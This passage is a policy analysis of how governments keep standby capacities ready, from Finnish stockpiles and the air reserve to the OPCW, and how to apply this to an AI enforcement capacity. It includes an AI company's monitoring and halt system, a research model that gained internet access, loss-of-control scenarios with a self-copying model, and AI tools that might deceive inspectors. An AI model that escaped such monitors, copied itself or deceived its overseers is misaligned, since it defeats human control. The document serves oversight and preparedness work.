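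A government can also leave the reserve with its suppliers. Finland requires many companies to hold their own reserves of critical raw materials. The American stockpile has used vendor-managed inventory, in which a manufacturer stores the government's drugs and sells them to ordinary customers before they expire. The government saves on warehouses and waste, but a manufacturer that runs short has a reason to draw on the reserve. The contract therefore needs to set a minimum level, and someone has to count the stock in person.

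Finns pay for their reserves partly through a levy on energy. At the National Emergency Supply Agency's published rates, a household that uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year pays €0.65, and a driver who buys 1,000 litres of petrol pays €6.80. The larger cost is the money tied up in the goods. The agency values its fund at about €2 billion, most of it in stockpiles. At an assumed interest rate of 3 percent, that capital costs €60 million a year, or about €11 per resident.

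Finland's full incremental cost is hard to work out. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that government branches do not monitor what they spend on security of supply, and that the state budget does not itemise it. The auditors also warned that risks in the companies belonging to the fund remain hidden.

The agency's record in the pandemic was mixed. In the spring of 2020 it released protective equipment from its stores, which many countries could not do. But it bought Chinese masks through unfamiliar middlemen. The masks turned out to be unfit for hospital use, and the agency's director resigned. The staff had spent years rotating grain and fuel, which gave them little practice at buying masks in an emergency.

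Medicines are harder to rotate than grain because drugs differ in shelf life and in how many patients use them. Finland requires drug companies and hospitals to stock enough of important medicines to cover several months of normal use. When the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health drafted a reform of these rules, it took into account a government commitment to reduce medicine waste.

### Airliners pledged to the US military

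Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from 1951, American airlines promise aircraft and crews to the military for emergencies. In return, the military gives them its ordinary passenger and cargo business. GAO's *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (1978) explained that the program was attractive because the Pentagon got emergency airlift without having to buy the aircraft, pay the crews or maintain anything in peacetime.

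ClearanceJobs' *Civil Reserve Air Fleet Gets Activated Providing More Evacuation Support for Refugees* (2021) quotes contract rules that require an airline to commit at least 40 percent of its suitable fleet, with four cockpit crews for each aircraft. Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* adds that an airline must already have flown comparable commercial services for a year and passed an inspection by military pilots and mechanics. After that, the military reviews its safety, maintenance and finances every six months. Aircraft and crews must be ready within 24 to 72 hours of being called up.

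Airlines earn points for each aircraft they pledge, and the points determine their share of the military's business. They can pool points in teams. The military can call up the fleet in three stages, for a regional crisis, a major war or a national mobilisation. According to GAO's *Military Airlift* (2013), airlines had committed 64 aircraft to the first stage, 308 to the second and 554 to the third.

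The Pentagon paid the member airlines about $2 billion in fiscal year 2012. Only part of such business is guaranteed. For fiscal 2005, the Congressional Research Service (2006) put the guaranteed amount at $418 million and expected more than $1.5 billion of other work. A contract listed by AFCEA has a face value of $4 billion for the two years to September 2026, or about $2 billion a year.

Almost all of this money pays for flights that the military needs anyway, so it belongs in both C and B. Readiness may even save money when airliners replace military aircraft, since GAO cites an Air Mobility Command analysis in which airliners carried cargo for 22 to 35 percent less per pound. But B should be the price of the cheapest alternative, and the law generally requires the Pentagon to use member airlines whenever they are available. If nonmember airlines would have charged less, the difference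 is part of the price of the reserve.

The military has activated the fleet three times. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, the fleet supplied 62 percent of the Air Force's passenger capacity and 27 percent of its cargo capacity, according to GAO's *Military Airlift* (1996). The military called up passenger aircraft in 2003 for the invasion of Iraq. In August 2021, it activated 18 aircraft from six airlines to help evacuate people from Afghanistan, according to USTRANSCOM's *Afghanistan Evacuation Support*. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the command had activated the aircraft it needed within the required time.

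The last of these was a small test, since the fleet then had 450 aircraft. Even so, it contrasts sharply with the 2019 order to the reserve cargo ships, which found more than a third of them out of action. An airliner that carried paying passengers yesterday has a current crew and recent maintenance, and its owner loses money every day it is broken. The ships' age also explains some of the difference, but an airline would not have kept a fleet that old in daily service.

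### Inspectors for an inspection that nobody has requested

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries comply with the treaty banning chemical weapons. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspicious site in another member state. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

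No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No state has requested the treaty's formal investigation of an alleged chemical attack either. An inspectorate that existed only for these two tasks would have gone unused for almost three decades.

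The OPCW's inspectors have instead spent much of that time visiting ordinary chemical plants. The budget in OPCW (2025) allows for 210 such inspections in 2026 and allocates €33.2 million of its €82.9 million total to verification. The visits give inspectors regular practice at working as a team, questioning a plant's managers and comparing its records with its equipment.

New inspectors qualify for both routine and emergency missions, and the OPCW then adds courses for emergency work. In the year to May 2025 it provided about 120 places on courses covering subjects including live chemical agents, breathing apparatus, field laboratories and negotiation. If each place cost €10,000, including travel and staff time, the total would be €1.2 million, less than 4 percent of the verification budget. This figure is only illustrative and excludes equipment and help from member states, but it shows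 how cheap special training can be when inspectors are already employed for routine work.

The OPCW has never faced the test it was built for, but its staff have done similar work. Nine of its inspectors volunteered for the UN's 2013 investigation in Syria, according to Uzumcu (2024), a former head of the OPCW. Talks with the Syrian government delayed them for months, and training would not have shortened that delay. They were in Damascus when the Ghouta attack took place on 21 August, and the UN sent them to investigate it first.

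A later inquiry in Syria started without a trained staff. In 2015 the UN and the OPCW set up a joint body to establish who was responsible for the attacks, with a one-year mandate that the Security Council renewed once. Sellström, who advised the body, recalls in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that it had no permanent staff and took a long time to become functional in each round. The body reached findings on several attacks, but he estimates that it was effective for no more than about six months of each year-long round.

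Routine work preserves skills only in people who stay, and the OPCW makes its inspectors leave after seven years. Even if everyone served the full term, a seventh of them would leave each year, and the average inspector would have three and a half years' experience. The OPCW says this rule makes it harder to keep the right mix of specialists. Its member states have responded by letting it rehire former inspectors, and in 2025 they allowed exceptions for other staff too.

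### Vaccine plants paid to stand ready

In 2012 HHS, the US health department, signed contracts worth about $400 million for three centres that would develop vaccines and drugs in ordinary times and make them in bulk in an emergency. It agreed to put $163 million over eight years into one of them, a plant in Baltimore owned by Emergent BioSolutions. The centres were supposed to be able to make 50 million doses of pandemic influenza vaccine within four months.

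The plan depended on the plants having enough work to keep their staff in practice. The Baltimore plant got a few small development orders, including one for a Zika vaccine, but it had not produced a vaccine on the scale an emergency would require. HHS had paid for a building and some equipment and assumed that a workforce able to run them at full speed would follow.

In May 2020 HHS gave Emergent an order worth $628 million, most of it to reserve space for COVID-19 vaccines at about $27 million a month. Emergent also contracted with Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca to make the active ingredient of both vaccines in Baltimore. In June, a manufacturing expert working for the government warned that the plant had too few trained staff and a record of quality problems. Emergent had to hire and train people while starting up two new processes.

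In early 2021, material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's at Emergent's plant, ruining up to 15 million doses' worth. Production stopped in April after FDA inspectors found poor cleaning and inadequate training, and resumed in late July. The government and Emergent ended their contract that November. In 2022, House investigators concluded that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had been wasted, and blamed inexperienced staff and high turnover, among other causes.

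Idleness was only part of the problem. Making two similar vaccines in one plant was risky for any company, and better managers would have acted on the warnings. But large-scale production would have exposed many of these weaknesses years earlier, when a spoiled batch would have meant lost money rather than missed vaccinations. The reservation fee made this worse because it paid for space whether or not the plant produced anything usable.

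Another plant in the same programme, in Holly Springs, North Carolina, was used regularly to make seasonal influenza vaccine. HHS helped Novartis build the plant, which now belongs to CSL Seqirus. Each year it has to produce a new version of the vaccine, satisfy the FDA and deliver on time, which is close to what an influenza pandemic would require. No such pandemic has occurred since the FDA licensed the plant in 2014, so nobody knows how well it would do, but it is much more likely to succeed than a plant that has never made a vaccine in bulk.

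### Where routine use falls short

Routine work maintains only the skills it uses. OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants, where companies usually cooperate, so they get little practice in dealing with a government that is accused of hiding weapons and may not cooperate. For years inspectors also gained experience of dangerous sites by watching countries destroy chemical weapons, but the last declared stockpile was gone by July 2023. The OPCW now has to provide that experience through courses in countries such as Slovakia and Serbia. Sellström thinks inspectors also need more training in forensics and criminal investigation.

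Paperwork for emergencies can lapse too. By May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 member states had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not provided information about radio frequencies. Persistent reminders seem to help. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2024) reported that 22 states had given permanent clearance for special flights, and a year later the number had risen to 51.

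In the air fleet, big airlines with fixed schedules pledge most of the aircraft but get little practice, because they seldom fly for the military. Charter airlines, which can fly wherever and whenever a customer wants, do most of the peacetime military work. The Pentagon has never called up the third stage, so the airlines have never had to deliver the whole fleet. None of them can carry the largest military vehicles, so the Air Force keeps its own transport aircraft for those.

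Ordinary work can also crowd out preparation. The OPCW held no exercises for challenge inspections or investigations of alleged use in the year to May 2024, though it ran training courses. It has since created an Office of Special Missions, a core group of staff who organise emergency operations. Giving the task to specific people is a sensible remedy, as long as managers don't move them to routine inspections whenever those fall behind.

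Military crews also need flying practice, and about 80 percent of the hours they require come from flights that usually carry passengers or cargo. When a load goes to an airline, a military crew cannot train on it. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created enough flights for both, but in 2013 officials expected demand to fall by at least 66 percent. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to use its records of training hours to see when crews had flown enough, and then pass further loads to the airlines.

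The capacity shrinks when ordinary work declines. The number of charter aircraft in the fleet fell from more than 60 in 2003 to 19 in April 2008, then rose to 29 the next month. Smaller airlines pay larger ones a commission for the use of their points, which had reached 9 percent of revenue. The military capped it at 5 percent to try to keep the smaller airlines interested. It has little control over the supply of aircraft. Aviation Week's *USAF* reports a warning from the Air Force's mobility chief that manufacturers are building too few widebody airliners, which could weaken the reserve.

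The OPCW's 210 plant inspections for 2026 are 13 percent fewer than the 241 it plans for 2027. The Indian delegation objected to the cut and argued that the organisation could afford 241 without a larger budget. A government that relies on routine work for readiness should treat a cut in that work as a cut in readiness, even if the emergency budget stays the same.

Routine use also makes inspectors dependent on those they inspect. The OPCW may one day have to search a country that helps to pay its salaries. Member states' contributions cover €80 million of its €82.9 million budget for 2026, and 32 states were behind on their payments. A fixed scale of contributions and the ban on refusing an inspection limit any one state's leverage. Regulators that need companies' cooperation for daily work, such as routine tests of AI models, would have similar reasons to avoid offending those companies.

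The military has to keep its airlines willing to take part. Some told GAO in 2013 that they would reconsider their membership if revenue fell too far, and an airline can refuse a flight it considers too risky, even during an activation. With 24 airlines in the fleet in 2021, the Pentagon could manage without one of them. HHS was in a weaker position in Baltimore, where it relied on one contractor for two of its main vaccines.

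People with ordinary jobs are busy when the emergency comes, and this limit is the hardest to remove. The inspectorate in the earlier example has 100 trained inspectors, but only 20 are free unless it stops its routine inspections. Similarly, a hospital cannot count masks it needs this week as a reserve, which is why Finland measures its stocks in months of normal use. The air fleet handles the problem by requiring four crews per aircraft and calling up most of the aircraft only in a major war, when the country would accept cancelled flights. An agency can also decide in advance which routine work it will stop and tell the people who depend on that work.

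## Keeping an AI enforcement capacity ready

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In this kind of development, AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The signatories asked for the ability to slow it down but left open when anyone should use that ability. They were therefore describing a standby capacity, made up of the staff, records, legal powers and technical means to make AI developers and data centres obey a restriction.

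The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded in August with 23 preparatory measures. IFP wants the government to work out in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and to set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would push it to move computing power and researchers into safety work or into products based on existing models. IFP does not think today's automation justifies this. Its measures include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, and a consortium to develop equipment for checking how data centres use their chips.

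*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, is a rival plan for a bigger CAISI that could warn the president directly in an emergency. It puts the cost at $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million for setup.

A draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team goes much further. It would halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers could build it safely. Member states would gather their AI chips into monitored sites and face inspections within 24 hours of a credible warning. Most of these measures would be in use from the day the agreement took effect, but the powers to disable or seize violators' hardware would be on standby.

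### Which parts exist

| Part | In place by late 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere | Secure funding and enough staff in the US |
| Inspectors | Export-control officers who check on shipped goods | People trained to check what a data centre is computing |
| Chip and data-centre records | Export licences, companies' sales records | An up-to-date register of where chips are |
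| Verification equipment | Research designs, few working prototypes | Devices that both sides of an agreement would trust |
| Legal orders | EU powers over models, US export controls | A US law written for AI shutdowns |
| Halt procedures | Companies' own systems | Regular tests that a government can observe |

The European Union has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request measures up to and including withdrawing a model from the EU market, according to Alex Goryachev, who writes about AI governance. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July and sent to a House committee, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Companies that don't comply could be fined up to $20 million a day, CPO Magazine reports.

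The US government has already stretched an older law to similar effect. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). But a product's withdrawal is easy to check because customers notice it at once, whereas nobody outside a company would notice if it secretly continued a research project.

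China has included AI in its general emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Guidelines issued that September define four levels of severity and set out what AI companies should do before, during and after an incident. Using the general system helps readiness because responding to floods and epidemics keeps it in practice. But the rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and Zhang and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped.

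Most other countries have done less. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. It also found clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises.

CAISI's funding has been small and unsteady. In 2024, its first full budget year, its parent agency received $10 million to set it up, but the agency's overall budget was cut by more than 10 percent, according to ARI's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). President Biden requested $50 million for 2025, according to Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). By May 2026, CAISI's working budget was about $15 million, part of it from a temporary loan, according to IFP. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. Representative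 Jay Obernolte told colleagues that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A House draft described in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body* would authorise that sum, but Congress would still have to vote each year to provide it.

The other agencies are larger but have wider duties. The UK AI Security Institute started with £100 million, and FAS put CAISI's 2025 budget at about a tenth of its British counterpart's. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they cover all of the EU's AI law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American exports, received $191 million in fiscal 2024 to cover all controlled products, not just AI chips.

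Turnover is a danger for all of them because AI companies want to hire the same people. CAISI's first director left in February 2025, and four months later the Commerce Secretary changed the centre's name and mandate. If CAISI grew to the 184 staff that IFP recommends and lost 20 percent a year, it would have to hire 37 people annually to stay the same size. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill summarised on congress.wiki (2026), would extend through 2035 the special authority that CAISI's parent agency has to hire technical experts. That would speed up hiring but would not stop people leaving.

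### Tests that models outgrow

An evaluator's main equipment is a set of tests of whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Once the best models pass a test easily, evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish a dangerous new model from its predecessors. The test becomes obsolete even though it still runs perfectly.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that tests go out of date faster than IFP budgeted for. Its budget assumes that tests, once built, can run for "many years before needing major updates", so that CAISI can later move the people who built them to other work.

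METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, describes models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons on METR's mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

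This gives a rough estimate of how long a new test will be useful. If its longest task takes a person H hours, the best model's horizon is h hours, and horizons double every D months, the horizon will reach the longest task after

U = D × log₂(H / h)

months. The table uses h = 27 and two doubling times: METR's latest, and the roughly seven months that IFP cited in August.

| Longest task in the test | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
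|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 9 months | 18 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |

The estimate is crude, because a test is still somewhat useful when models complete its hardest task half the time, and tests of biological knowledge may become outdated at a different rate from tests of programming. But even at the slower rate, a test that contains a year's work would last less than four years.

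Harder tests are also slow and expensive to build. Suppose an agency wants to measure how people perform on a 2,000-hour task, and pays three experts $200,000 each to attempt it. This costs $600,000 and takes about a year. At METR's rate of progress, more than half of the test's 22-month useful life has passed by the time the experts finish.

Britain's experience with cyber tests was similar. In April 2026 a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By 1 December two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run, as the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The lack of active defenders helped the models, as did a setup error that gave them extra access at the start. The institute can still compare models by how quickly and cheaply they succeed.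 But models beat its hardest network about eight months after first beating the small one, and the institute needs a harder network to find out what the next models cannot do.

The best way to keep testing capacity ready is to use it routinely. An institute that tests every important model before release quickly finds out which tests have become too easy, whereas a mothballed institute would find out during an emergency. Routine testing doesn't replace outdated tests, so the institute also needs a rule for when to replace them, such as whenever the best model passes half of a set, and a few tests in reserve that no model has passed.

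Reconstitution is also a poor plan because AI is changing so quickly. FAS expects its enlarged centre to take more than 18 months to reach full capacity. Over 18 months at METR's rate, the horizon doubles five times and becomes 32 times as long. A government that waited for a clear danger before hiring would end up with an agency designed for much weaker models.

### How records, equipment and inspectors would decay

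Chip records go out of date because chips move and because companies keep buying more. Suppose a government stops updating a complete register. If each year owners move 10 percent of their chips and the number in use doubles, the register will give the right location for only 45 percent of chips after one year and 20 percent after two. Most of that loss comes from new chips, so recording new sales matters more than tracking down old chips.

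BIS routinely does some of this when it licenses chip exports. Each application shows who is buying the chips and where they will go, and IFP recommends that BIS track sales of American chips more generally. Export licences don't cover chips that American companies buy for domestic use, which are the ones a domestic restriction would mostly affect. A cheap check would be to pick a few data centres at random each year and compare their chips' serial numbers with the register.

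Verification equipment would let one government or company check another's computing without seeing its secrets. IFP describes several kinds, including a meter attached to a data centre, whose power readings could indicate whether the centre is training a model or serving customers. Another is an automatic spot check that could re-run a small sample of the work to check whether the results match what the owner declared. None of these is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. If a fifth of them left each year and were not replaced, about 16 would remain after five years. Much of what they know is probably still tacit, as it was for the engineers who made Fogbank.

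The equipment would age quickly as well. A meter calibrated for one generation of chips may misread the next, so stored devices could become useless even if they still work. Installing some of them in working data centres would let engineers discover the problem when new chips arrive. IFP suggests that companies could also use the devices to show one another that they are not training models on dangerous biological data, which would give them a purpose in ordinary times.

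IFP also proposes a contest that resembles a full-scale exercise. Each team would get a small cluster of AI chips, drawing less than a megawatt, and would sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, and for catching others that broke one. This avoids the main weakness of scripted exercises, because the teams that cheat choose their own methods and have a reason to succeed.

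Inspectors have less routine work than any other part of the enforcement capacity. Checking exported chips against their licences would keep them used to entering data centres and reading equipment labels, but it would not teach them to work out what the chips are computing. They would need the meters and spot checks for that, and refreshers about twice a year if their skills fade at the average rate for practical tasks. They would also need to practise with an obstructive host, as the nuclear inspectors in Jordan did. Chemical inspectors rarely get that practice on ordinary visits.

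The agency could draw some of its expertise from outside. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory that would work for the Commerce Department on AI security and export controls. Its researchers would have regular work between emergencies, as the weapons experts on the UN's roster do. Private auditors could also help. An Illinois law requires AI developers to have a third-party audit every year, according to CPO Magazine, so people outside the companies will know their systems. A government would have to sign auditors up in advance and check that they were not auditing the company they might have to inspect.

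### Responses that fail at a single gap

A gap in one of these parts may cripple the whole response. In an August 2026 pilot, Mengesha and colleagues tried to identify which government capabilities AI emergencies would require. They sorted scenarios into four classes: attacks with AI-designed biological weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI-assisted seizures of power, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control. For each scenario, they judged whether each capability would apply, whether a government could deploy it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

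In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities rated had no substitute. If each of those 12 had a 95 percent chance of working and they failed independently, the chance that all of them worked would be only 54 percent. Far fewer capabilities were indispensable in biological scenarios, and existing institutions could already handle parts of those scenarios. In the worst scenarios, one more group became indispensable, the capabilities for containing computing power, models, their deployment and the infrastructure behind them, which is roughly what an AI enforcement capacity is for.

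These results are a reason to look for gaps, but they do not yet measure them. The pilot covered only a fifth of the capabilities on its list, and the team rated them itself instead of asking a panel of experts. Rating each capability as either necessary or not also makes the response look more fragile than it may be, since a slow inspectorate is still better than none. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the specific results tentative.

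### Exercises for orders, live drills for halts

Officials need practice using their legal powers, including deciding who signs an order, under which law, and what happens if the company goes to court. A tabletop exercise suits this well because the work is discussion and paperwork. Mengesha and colleagues offer a ready-made scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials would have to say who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and what law would let them order the cloud company to shut the machines down. They could then draft the missing orders, as British officials drafted an emergency law after Exercise Cygnus.

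In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a tabletop exercise in which more than 50 experts from government and industry talked through an AI security incident. It held a second exercise that September and published a guide to sharing information in January 2025. The exercises concerned attacks on or through AI systems, so they gave officials little practice in ordering a developer to stop.

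Halting a data centre is a practical task that needs a live drill. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes between circuit-breakers and escalation. A circuit-breaker is an automatic stop that engineers install in advance, like the systems that suspend trading on a stock exchange. It suits accidents, in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. Escalation is a series of steps that officials authorise one at a time, and it suits an AI system that actively resists. A circuit-breaker is much easier to keep ready, since its owner can trip it on an ordinary day and reset it. Nobody can rehearse the last steps of an escalation, such as cutting power to a region, except on paper.

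OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system the company has built for its own research, which stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. Monitoring software reads a model's reasoning and actions, and when it finds a problem it can send the job's identification number to the control system. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission, and refuse if it does not. The delay occurs because these computers store recent permissions for a short time. If the control system fails or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request.

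That last feature protects well against hidden decay, because a broken control system stops the work, so somebody has to repair it. But the system covers research, while OpenAI's public products have separate arrangements. OpenAI also owns the system and decides when to use it.

For a government, the 35 seconds would be a tiny part of the readiness time. Suppose evaluators need two days to confirm a danger, lawyers and a minister need one day to issue an order, and the company needs six hours to check that the order is genuine. The halt then takes three and a quarter days, and an instantaneous switch would barely shorten it. A drill should begin with the steps before the switch, because they need the most practice.

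In a useful drill, an official would send the company an unannounced order to stop the jobs on one named cluster of chips. The company would authenticate the order and stop the jobs, and the government would confirm the stop independently, ideally from the power meters. The company would then restart the work, which also needs practice. The restart would help show how much disruption a halt causes, and Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the harm is manageable.

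The price of the idle chips is

drill cost = N × p × t

where N is the number of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, p is the hourly price of renting one, and t is the number of hours they stand idle. At an assumed $3 an hour, stopping 100,000 accelerators for 35 seconds costs about $2,900. An hour costs $300,000 and a full day $7.2 million. The true cost is higher if a training run loses work it had not saved, and lower if the company schedules its maintenance for the same time, though planned maintenance would spoil the surprise.

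Long halts can be expensive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. At $3 an hour per accelerator, eleven idle days would cost $79 million for every 100,000 accelerators, although a company can give paused chips other work. By the same rough arithmetic, the proposed American fine of $20 million a day exceeds the rental value of the chips only for companies with fewer than about 278,000 accelerators to stop. A larger company, or one close to overtaking a rival, might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop.

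### An illustrative yearly budget

IFP's $84 million is simple to reconstruct. It starts from a government salary of $195,200, multiplies it by 1.8 to include benefits, offices and other support, and adds 10 percent for further overheads. Contracts and computing then add 10 and 8 percent:

184 × $195,200 × 1.8 × 1.1 × 1.18 = $83.9 million

Almost all of that pays for people who build tests, run them and share the results. It includes no separate money for inspections or halts, and IFP calls it a minimum.

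The enforcement capacity budget below uses IFP's rounded figure of $350,000 per staff member and the prices given earlier of about $800,000 for a large tabletop exercise and $20 million for a full-scale inspection exercise. IFP says a single large rack of AI chips can cost over $3 million and a good test cluster tens of millions. The other numbers are assumptions, chosen to show which items matter.

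| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 40 people: $14 million | 120 people: $42 million |
| Inspectors, record-keepers and lawyers | 20 people: $7 million | 80 people: $28 million |
| Exercises | Two tabletops: $1.6 million | Four tabletops, and a field exercise every four years: $8.2 million |
| Renewal of tests | 10 new sets at $500,000: $5 million | 30 new sets at $1 million: $30 million |
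| Test hardware, replaced every three years | One $3 million rack: $1 million | A $30 million cluster: $10 million |
| Halt drills | Two, each stopping 50,000 accelerators for an hour at $2: $0.2 million | Four, each stopping 500,000 accelerators for two hours at $4: $16 million |
| **Total** | **$28.8 million** | **$134.2 million** |

The low case is about a third of IFP's $84 million and close to what the White House requested for CAISI in 2027. The high case is 1.6 times IFP's figure and falls within FAS's range. Neither includes the cost of setting up a highly secure computing centre, which FAS expects to be large. Staff make up most of the cost in the low case and about half in the high case. Halt drills are cheap when they are short. A law could make the companies pay for them, but the loss to the economy would be the same.

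Much of this cost would overlap with the cost of CAISI's ordinary work. If CAISI already had its $84 million, it would be employing the evaluators anyway, and it could renew most of its tests as long as it did not move the people who build them. Enforcement would then add the cost of the inspectors, record-keepers, lawyers, exercises, hardware and drills, which comes to $9.8 million in the low case and $62.2 million in the high case. The $100 million that the House draft would authorise could cover CAISI's ordinary work plus the added cost in the low case, but not in the high case.

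Dividing each yearly cost by the chance of needing the capacity gives the loss it must avert to break even.

| Yearly cost | 2% chance of need each year | 10% chance of need each year |
|---|---|---|
| $9.8 million (low, added to a funded CAISI) | $490 million | $98 million |
| $28.8 million (low, full cost) | $1.4 billion | $288 million |
| $62.2 million (high, added to a funded CAISI) | $3.1 billion | $622 million |
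| $134.2 million (high, full cost) | $6.7 billion | $1.3 billion |

These sums are small beside the damage from a large cyberattack or an epidemic, so keeping the capacity can be justified even if the probability is low. But the loss in the formula is net of any harm the enforcement does. A restriction that prevented a disaster might also delay new medicines, and a halt ordered by mistake would do harm with no benefit. If the capacity made false alarms more common, it would have to avert more damage when the danger was real.

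By the same formula, cutting test renewal is a poor way to save money. Dropping it from the low case reduces the cost by $5 million, or 17 percent. But if outdated tests lowered the capacity's chance of working from 80 to 40 percent, the break-even loss at a 2 percent chance of need would rise from $1.8 billion to $3 billion.

### Busy agencies can still be unready

AI is changing so fast that an enforcement agency might never have a quiet year. New models arrive every few months, companies constantly apply for chip licences, and incidents keep happening. If so, the long idleness that ruined the draft boards and the Nevada test site would not be a danger here.

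This is probably right about evaluators and licensing officers, but it is wrong about people who would inspect a data centre with a hostile operator or order a halt, since those tasks may not come up for years however busy the rest of the agency is. Heavy demand can even draw staff away from preparedness, as it did in Britain when preparations for leaving the European Union took most of the emergency planners.

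IFP recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026, the government was still largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and weeks later CISA, which helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model. Everyone involved had plenty of work on AI, but they had not rehearsed responding to a release like this. A small group with time reserved for enforcement, like the chemical inspectorate's Office of Special Missions, would cost a few million dollars a year.

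Incident reporting is one kind of constant demand that does help, because each report tests whether the company and the regulator know whom to call. California requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

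### What AI tools can preserve

AI could slow several kinds of decay. A model that has read every inspection report could train new inspectors, interview experts before they leave, and explain why a procedure exists. It could also write and check new tests, which would reduce the largest uncertain cost in the budget. IFP also describes AI inspectors, trusted systems that would examine a company's secret data, report only whether the company had broken an agreement, and then erase their memory. Using them would avoid the decay that occurs when human inspectors forget their training or leave for higher pay.

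An agency may be least able to trust its AI tools during an AI emergency. If a widely used model is deceiving its operators, it may also deceive an inspectorate that relies on it. A halt order might also shut off the agency's own tools if the agency rents them from the company it is halting. People still have to sign the order and defend it in court.

An agency can reduce this risk by keeping a model from a different developer on its own computers and holding some drills without AI. FAS cites an estimate that a government cluster for testing advanced models would need only 128 to 512 high-end chips. Renting 128 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each would cost about $2.2 million a year, and renting 512 at $3 would cost about $13.5 million, not including strong security. AI tools will probably let an agency manage with fewer people, but having no experts who can work without them would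 be unwise.

### Rules for a technology that changes

A government that prepares its rules in advance may prepare the wrong ones. Many proposals define dangerous AI by the amount of computing used to train it. The MIRI team acknowledges that better algorithms reduce the size of the cluster a dangerous project would need, so a threshold that catches every such project today could miss them in a few years. Britain's influenza plan failed in a similar way. A bad rule can also do harm before anyone enforces it, if companies arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

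An enforcement body should keep its ability to act and leave details like the threshold open. Most of the budget above pays for things that do not depend on where the threshold is set, such as people who can enter a data centre, a current register of chips, and a halt procedure that works. The World Internet Conference's report defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed computing threshold. Such a definition stays useful for longer than a fixed threshold, but it relies on tests, which have to be renewed.

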